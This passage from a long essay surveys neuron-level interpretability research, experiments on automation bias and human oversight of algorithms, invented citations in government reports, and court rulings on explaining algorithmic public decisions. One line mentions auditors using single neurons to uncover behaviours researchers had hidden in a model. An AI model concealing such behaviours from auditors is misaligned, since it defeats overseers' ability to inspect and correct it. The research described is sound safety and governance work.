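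In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped promote the superposition theory, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was largely a mistake. He re-examined the neuron for cats and cars and found that it detects V-shapes. It responds to a cat's face, a car's front and a V-shaped flame because they share an outline. He thinks that much of what looks like arbitrary mixing arises when a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

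Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand another 2 to 4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single job.

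Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that this figure and the new 90% figure are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison, using the same network, still shows a very large change. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to the older model, GPT-2 XL, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

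Other teams have reached compatible results by different routes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that researchers can trace a computation through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and Saint John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

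Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a given passage. It distinguished passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. This is impressive, but if the neuron responds only rarely, most of the passages the model picks out would be false alarms, as with the water mains. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix meanings.

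Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks its standard for what counts as one meaning is too loose. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it, since a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another.

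The more serious objection seems to be that a dictionary of neurons, though a great help in reading a network, doesn't by itself explain the network's outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Those neurons generally relate to that fact, so people can make sense of them, but an explanation of one output might still have to describe a great many at once.

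The large laboratories are setting more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency and do not imply that full understanding is impossible. But an authority that buys a model today should not expect a complete account of how it works soon.

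Partial accounts are already useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions showed, for instance, that a model had inferred a user's gender or occupation from context, which an auditor would want to know about a system that reads benefit claims. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description may mislead a human reader even when the third model decodes it correctly. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

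Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text usually did so better than a keyword search but less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For many practical jobs, then, training a second model still works better than understanding the first. Single neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

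It is hard to say whether understanding of the models is catching up with them, because both are changing quickly. Horvitz and West warned in a *Science* editorial that the chance to keep AI intelligible is shrinking. Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* quotes their fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", a danger that no research method can remove. An office with a cheap system that seems to work has little reason to pay anyone to find out how it works.

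### What an intelligible model would give an office

If the research succeeded and a specialist could trace any output of a network back to the facts that produced it, the office would know why the network gave a family a high score, but not why families get into difficulty. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. This distinction applies to her own models too. Anyone can read the rule that predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, but nobody can tell from it whether they commit more crimes or police watch them more closely, or what would keep them out of trouble. The rule about asthma was visible in Caruana's readable model, but recognizing that it was dangerous required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

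An intelligible model gives an office a better idea of when the model will fail, which testing alone may not reveal. It does not supply the causal knowledge the office needs to change an outcome. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which the machine prints on images taken at the bedside. A hospital that knows this can expect trouble when it buys new machines, which it could not have predicted from test results on the old ones. The two camps therefore disagree less on this point than they suppose, because even someone who cares only about reliability has a reason to want to know how the network works.

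The people affected by a decision need a different kind of explanation from the one an engineer needs. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience. A specialist may understand a small network of probabilities, while most people prefer a short list of weighted factors. A trace through several thousand neurons might satisfy an engineer but be useless to a claimant with a month to appeal. Someone would have to shorten it for her, and the shortened version could misrepresent the model in the same ways as LIME's explanations.

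The claimant need not read the trace herself, however. Weber's tram passenger could ride without understanding the motor because an engineer could explain it to him or to a court. If independent specialists could read the network, the claimant would be in the same position, provided she could get one of them to examine her case and tell her which recorded fact had counted against her. She could then check whether that fact was true.

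## Whether officials believe the outputs, and what corrects them

A caseworker sees a family's score long before any specialist could examine how the network produced it. According to the regression argument, she will trust the score without testing it. Researchers can measure how often people do this by giving them wrong advice in experiments.

A high rate of agreement with a system is weak evidence that people trust it too much, because people who follow a good system are usually right to do so. The experiments therefore need a comparison, either with what people decide unaided or with how they treat the same advice from a human expert.

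### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Some of the clearest evidence for the argument comes from experiments with puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or deliberation. They contrast this with using a calculator, where the person hands over one task and keeps control of the reasoning.

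Their participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. People consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it gave the wrong answer, they adopted that answer 80% of the time.

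In a later experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people solved in both experiments:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
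| Later experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Pay and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But people given both still did 19 points worse with a faulty chatbot than without one. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with it and 65% without it, although about half its answers were wrong.

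The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 80% figure, which exaggerates it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people who worked alone got more than half the puzzles wrong.

The same figures show that people can surrender their judgment and still do better. If the chatbot is right with probability q and people treat it the same way however reliable it is, the first experiment implies that people solve 31.5 + 39.5·q per cent of the puzzles. This exceeds 45.8% once q passes 0.36, so even a chatbot that is usually wrong could raise their accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Their experiments support the claim that people often stop judging for themselves, but someone who cares only about error rates need not object to that.

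None of these participants was deciding about another person, and none had a case file or a colleague to consult. Wharton Executive Education (2026) extrapolates a long way from a puzzle about a bat and a ball when it describes the findings as significant for anyone who manages people.

*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026), a *Stanford Law Review* essay, applies the idea to the police. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The software's manufacturer said trained officers must independently corroborate any match.

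The case shows how much damage a missing check can do, but it is weak evidence about whether officers believe the software. An officer might skip the check because he trusts the match or because he wants to avoid a week of phone calls. We also can't tell from one wrongful arrest how many false matches the police investigated and dropped.

### How civil servants treat advice

Experiments on public decisions have had different results. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments, conducted in the Netherlands, on decisions about whether to keep school teachers in their jobs. They looked for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence. In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other information. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm,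 and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from the algorithm.

The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teachers' ethnic background and found that people were more willing to follow a prediction that matched a group stereotype. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

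The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such errors. If so, the result may not hold in countries without a similar scandal, or in the Netherlands ten years later.

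These experiments test whether a machine's advice has more influence than a person's, but someone could treat the two alike and still follow both too readily. This seems to have happened in an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, which Barot (2024) describes in *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides*, a review for the French data protection authority. Doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. But bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label, so what people say about trusting AI can be a poor guide to what they do.

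*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers who tried out a mock crime-prediction system also used it selectively, trusting and following its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. This limits both the harm a faulty system can do and the good a fair one can do. An officer who followed the advice only when he already agreed with it would make the same decisions as he would without it, though he might feel surer of them.

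People who use a system's outputs selectively can also add their own bias to the system's. In a laboratory task by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people estimated defendants' risk of offending with the help of an algorithm's score. According to Barot, they made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, could not judge their own performance or the algorithm's, and amplified its bias against some groups.

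Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score on the screen when they decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

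The workers were better placed to notice a strange score than the people solving puzzles, because they had heard the caller's account and could consult the county's records. A wrong but plausible score would be harder to notice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure increased it. The effect of time pressure is less clear for chatbots. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% without a time limit.

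### Officials who ignore the score

Some people reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would serve them better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones. Those who had seen the algorithm work, and sometimes make mistakes, tended to choose the human forecasts, even though these could have up to twice the error, according to Barot. They forgave human mistakes more readily than the algorithm's.

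Courts provide the best-known example outside the laboratory. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, with a presumption that those at low or moderate risk would not have to pay bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the effects in 2018, using data on more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the change, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

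This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials defer to any computer output. The judges had a score, a legal duty to consider it and a rule that favoured release, but most of the effect wore off over a few years. They may not have been wrong to resist. Stevenson found that the reform only slightly increased the total number of people released, and that missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

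*Judging Risk* also reports that judges differ greatly in how they use risk assessments and disagree about their value in sentencing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, suggests that some cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to legitimize punitive decisions. Those decisions eased pressures on the judges, such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny.

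Such a judge uses the score as a respectable reason for something she already wanted to do, not because she believes it too much. Her decision may therefore stand even if the defendant disproves the score. The regression argument is wrong about her state of mind, but the defendant is no better off. Neither she nor a judge who ignores the score has tested it.

The evidence as a whole fits a narrower version of the argument. People follow wrong advice most readily when they have little other information and the advice agrees with their first thought, while professionals with their own evidence or habits often don't follow it. An office that forecasts a family's difficulties two years ahead is closer to the first situation, because nobody there can observe those difficulties yet.

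### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A natural remedy is to give people an explanation with the output. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a 2026 experiment on how explanations affect the person who receives a decision. Researchers at two Dublin universities asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

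Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, the average person still leaned towards appealing.

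Higher trust is a gain only if the decision deserves it, though the study presents the result as good news for courts. A general explanation of how an AI system works reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did, even though the general explanation is the same for everyone, whether the ruling against them was right or wrong. The reason seems to be courtesy, since feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

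Courts should treat people with respect, but the effect might leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong and that 60% of people appeal, whether or not their ruling is wrong. A higher court then reviews 60 of the wrong rulings. If an explanation lowers the appeal rate to 50% for everyone, the court reviews only 50, and ten more people are left with a wrong ruling they would have challenged. These figures are invented, since the experiment measured intentions about an imaginary case. The court would also receive 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, so if it counted only appeals, it would see an improvement.

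Researchers testing whether explanations improve judgment have to measure whether people get better at telling right advice from wrong. In an experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine learning system and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not make their choices significantly more accurate overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately than they did without help. Among the Dutch police officers, explanations had no effect on trust.

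Making the whole model readable may not help people catch its mistakes. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula's terms and weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the formula were better at working out what it would predict when it used few facts, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual flat, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers think the extra information distracted them.

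This casts doubt on one hoped-for benefit of the interpretable models Rudin recommends, but not on her whole case. An analyst with weeks to study a model can find a faulty rule that a caseworker with ten minutes will miss. Analysts found the asthma rule this way.

Explanations help in some conditions. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. When the maze was hard, explanations that made the AI's suggestions easy to check reduced people's reliance on wrong ones. For example, a line drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see where it crosses a wall.

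Few explanations of risk scores can be checked against records. A caseworker can compare reported rent arrears with the rent account, but can't do the same for a contribution of 0.2 from "financial instability".

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. An office that lets staff pick the software they prefer may therefore end up with the version with which they miss the most errors.

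### Whether human oversight can work

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Green, who ran the experiment on defendants' risk, reviewed 41 such policies in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. They often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it when it is right. Worse, in his view, the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable and shift blame onto front-line staff, away from the agencies that buy the systems and the companies that build them.

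A reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers but also 7.8% of its right ones. Suppose a reviewer has the same rates with 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 50 are wrong. She corrects 21 errors and overturns 74 correct outputs, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 103. At those rates, her review reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 16% of the time. A reviewer who saw fewer wrong outputs would probably override less often, but she would also catch fewer of the errors.

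So the more accurate a system is, the more discerning its overseer has to be. This agrees with a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

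Green would instead put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and reject the plan. Agencies could still involve people in decisions, but they could not treat their presence as proof of safety.

Some replies accept his evidence but don't conclude that oversight is hopeless. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that a person can oversee a system effectively if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct, and the right intentions. On this view, many of the failures come from badly designed jobs. The Allegheny workers had the facts and could override the score, but a clerk who sees only a score and has forty more cases to finish that morning has too little information and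 time to use such a power well.

The legal scholar Johann Laux also wants to reform oversight, designing it around distrust of the overseers as well as of the AI. His proposals include limited terms of office, collective decisions and scrutiny by courts. His position is close to Green's and differs mostly in timing. Before a system goes into use, Green wants evidence that people can catch its errors.

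Agencies could get such evidence fairly cheaply. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and count how many their screeners spot. A benefits office could likewise plant wrong scores among real ones, as long as it withdrew the wrong ones before anyone acted on them. Staff would also get prompt feedback, which they cannot get from their ordinary work with two-year forecasts.

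Training may help too, although the best large trial did not measure this directly. Sultan Mehmood, Christoph Goessmann and Elliott Ash randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups. One received a legal chatbot and training in using it for judicial work, another received the chatbot and general training, and the third received only general training. Dawn's *Study finds AI use in trial courts results in over 6pc more* reports that the specific training led judges to use the chatbot more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions whose answers are hard to verify. This combination of chatbot and specific training was also associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

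Choosing tasks with easily checked results is sensible, and easier for people than catching every error. The trial did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the judges caught.

### Invented references in government documents

An error that is easy to find can still be published if nobody checks for it. Language models sometimes cite books and articles that do not exist. Anyone with a library catalogue can discover this in minutes, but in 2025 two governments published reports containing such citations.

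The Australian employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

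In May, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission published a report on children's health with more than 500 references. Journalists at the news website NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author of one of them, but she said she had not written it. Some of the report's web links contained a tag that OpenAI's tools add to citations. The White House attributed the problem to "formatting issues" and corrected the report.

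In both cases, the text went through people whose job was to check it, but outsiders found the errors. Two cases cannot show how common this is, and these came to light because the mistakes were so easy to prove. They also fit the regression argument imperfectly, since a reader may also skip the references in a human consultant's report because checking is dull and the document looks finished.

Rudge and the journalists could find the invented references because both governments had published the reports. Outsiders cannot read a family's risk score, because the office has to keep it confidential. Unless the office shows the score to the family, only the officials already using it can catch a mistake in it.

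## What public authorities owe the people they decide about

A family that sees its risk score can point out a wrong address or a debt it has already paid. Some philosophers argue that even when the records are correct and the forecast is accurate, an office wrongs the family if it acts on the score and cannot say why.

### Why an accurate decision might still wrong someone

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher made this argument about legitimacy, an authority's right to make decisions that others must accept. He uses "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithm. He adapted David Estlund's argument against giving power to those who know best. Someone can grant that an expert knows better and still ask, in Estlund's words, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher holds that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and follow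 them, and that relying heavily on algorithms makes both harder. He doubted that resisting such systems or adapting to them would solve the problem without sacrificing other things people value.

Someone who thinks that only results matter will reject Danaher's starting point. Kate Vredenburgh makes a more practical argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need to be able to look after their own interests within institutions that have power over them, which she calls informed self-advocacy. If a city refuses a woman a flat, she needs to know which facts counted against her so that she can decide whether to wait, move away or pay off a debt. She also needs to know whether the office followed its own rules, so that she can complain if it didn't. She can't learn either of these things from a score alone, even if the score is right.

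Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that authorities owe explanations to the whole political community. On his view, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those who hold power use it legitimately and with proper authority. The woman's neighbours therefore have a claim to an explanation even if she doesn't want one. Lazar requires an explanation even when the decision is correct, because outsiders may be unable to tell a correct decision from a lucky or a corrupt one.

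### Whether audits and appeals can replace reasons

Other scholars think authorities can meet most of these demands without explaining each output. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that a US agency can generally satisfy its legal duty to give reasons by disclosing what its algorithm is designed to predict, how the agency built it and how well it performed in tests. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people harmed by a decision want an explanation, because they usually want action. They suggested that auditors who compare a system's inputs with its outputs may protect people better than explanations do.

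An office can prove that it treated everyone by the same rule without revealing the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes how. Before deciding any cases, the office publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the program without revealing it. With each decision it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the same program produced the result from that person's data but doesn't disclose the program. An official who secretly lowered a rival's score could not produce a valid proof, but the method doesn't show whether the rule itself is good. Because nobody has to understand the program, the method also works in principle for a deep network, although a large one would need a great deal of computing.

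An audit that checks only a sample of decisions can estimate the error rate without identifying most of the people who received a wrong decision. Suppose a housing office decides 10,000 applications and such an audit finds an error rate of 2% in every group. That may be better than the office's previous record, but it still means about 200 wrong decisions. Appeals could identify them, but applicants who aren't given reasons don't know whether an appeal is worth making or what to argue.

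An appeal can make up for the missing reasons if an official ignores the score, decides the case again from the evidence and gives her own reasons. This works well for a dispute over income or residence, but less well for a two-year forecast about a family, because the reviewer may have no better evidence than the network had. So published audits provide much of what Lazar asks for, while Vredenburgh's applicant still depends on a good appeal.

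### Which explanations opacity prevents

"Explanation" can mean several things a public authority might provide, and opacity affects some more than others. Suppose a city gives flats only to people who have lived there for at least two years, and refuses a woman who has lived there for 14 months. The city can justify the rule by saying that flats are scarce and long-standing residents should come first. It can explain how the rule applies to her, since 14 months is less than 24. It can also trace the computation by showing how a program subtracted one date from another.

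Now suppose the city ranks applicants with a deep network that predicts who will fall behind with the rent. The city can still justify giving flats to reliable payers and defend the network with test results. But it can't fully justify the rule the network has learned, because nobody can state that rule. For example, the network may give weight to changes of address, and until someone discovers this, the city can't say whether it is fair to people who have fled a violent partner.

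Explaining the application to one case is harder still. The woman could learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the flat if her rent arrears had been €300 lower. That is useful to her, but it doesn't explain why arrears matter so much in her case or which other facts mattered in combination with them.

Tracing a deep learning system's computation is easy, but a court that ordered a trace would receive a complete record that no judge could use. A law that requires authorities to disclose their algorithms may therefore produce the one kind of explanation that is still available for an opaque system, even though the opacity makes that explanation worthless.

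### What courts have required

The best-known American case concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret.

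In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the scores and that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing scores to include a warning to judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that the scores rest on data about groups. This gave Loomis little of what Vredenburgh has in mind, since he could check his answers but still not know how each one affected his score.

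Teachers in Houston, Texas, had more success. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much each teacher improves pupils' test results, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. The supplier treated its software as a trade secret. An expert for the teachers received limited access but could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct an error in one person's data, because that would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores.

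In 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let their procedural due process claim go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He added that a court could strike down a policy that relied on such scores without making the company reveal its secrets. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they could not verify.

The Dutch system SyRI combined records from several government bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The state kept the risk model secret, partly so fraudsters could not adapt to it, and did not automatically tell people that it had flagged them. The organisations that sued suspected SyRI used deep learning, which the state denied. The District Court of The Hague could not settle the point because the state had not disclosed enough. In February 2020, the court ruled that the legislation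 behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. It accepted the aim of fighting fraud, but found the intrusion unjustified because the system was too hard to examine and check.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data (C-203/22, 2025). The case was about a private company, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the agency assessed the customer's credit automatically. When the customer asked how it had done so, the agency cited trade secrecy.

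The court suggested that a company might tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh both sides' interests. The GDPR also binds public bodies. The right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but in 2023 the same court had held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

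### A simple rule that excluded millions

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with little or no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how regulations made in 2022 allowed only online applications, and how automated checks of bank accounts and government databases then assessed them. One check could treat any deposit as income, so it might reject a woman whose sister had sent her money for their mother's medicine. The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people, but the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

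In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala found that the grant system's design had an "ulterior purpose". According to the judgment, as quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), the authorities had stayed within budget by "reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people".

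*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the organisations that brought the case, the databases have an error rate of 33% and the authorities reject 99% of appeals. The High Court found that appeals repeated the same flawed checks. If the system had rejected an applicant over a loan deposit, it would find the same deposit again on appeal. The high rejection rate proves little by itself, since most appeals might be unfounded, but the court's finding makes it more worrying.

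The state has appealed, arguing among other things that it cannot afford the changes. *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* (allAfrica) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. In late November the parties were still waiting for a ruling. The government is meanwhile holding back its policy on permanent income support.

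### Poland's prisoner risk scores

A dispute in Poland is at a much earlier stage. The prison service uses a program called PSORR to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Rzeczpospolita's *Najniższe ryzyko recydywy to 20 proc. Tak działa algorytm oceniający więźniów* describes how it works. A prison counsellor, a psychologist and a security officer independently answer questions about each prisoner. Some questions are about fixed facts, such as earlier convictions or age at first conflict with the law, and others are about things that can change, such as finances or addiction. The program turns the answers into a score from 20% to 100%, which can influence decisions on temporary leave and early release.

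In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the justice ministry for the source code, the full list of factors, their weights and the false positive and false negative rates. The ministry did not supply them. In late July 2026 the foundation complained to an administrative court about the ministry's failure to act, and by mid-October the court had not set a hearing. Spider's Web's *Tajny algorytm decyduje o wolności więźniów. Rząd milczy, sprawa w sądzie* (2026) quotes Marcin Szwed of the foundation, who argues that prisoners and their lawyers cannot effectively challenge the results without these details.

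The lowest possible score shows why the missing data matter. Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that no prisoner can score below 20%, although she is sure that some of her clients pose no risk. Paweł Kobes, a specialist in prison law at the University of Warsaw, answers that the risk is never zero. Even if he is right, her objection to the minimum could hold, because a risk above zero can still be far below 20%. Suppose 1,000 prisoners leave with the lowest score and 50 of them, or 5%, reoffend. If 20% is meant as a probability, the program overstates their risk fourfold. If it is only the bottom of a scale, it does no harm as long as judges know this.

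Tomasz Huminiak, who heads the prison division of a regional court, stresses that the scores do not bind judges. He finds the descriptive part of each report more useful than the percentages because it shows the data staff entered. He can then give a factor more or less weight than the program does. For example, he considers the chance of a job crucial for a man convicted of failing to pay child support. Whatever the program does, a prisoner may get reasons that someone can test from a judge who works this way, but not from one who simply adopts the percentage.

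The public doesn't know whether the developers derived the weights from data or chose them by judgment. *Rewolucyjny system PSORR-PL*, an announcement by Poland's prison service (Służba Więzienna), names two of the developers and calls the program the country's first fully computerised tool for comprehensive assessment of this risk. That description would fit a simple questionnaire with points for each answer, and nothing in it indicates a deep network.

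### The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems for deciding on public benefits and assessing the risk of reoffending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 also applies when an official takes the decision with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

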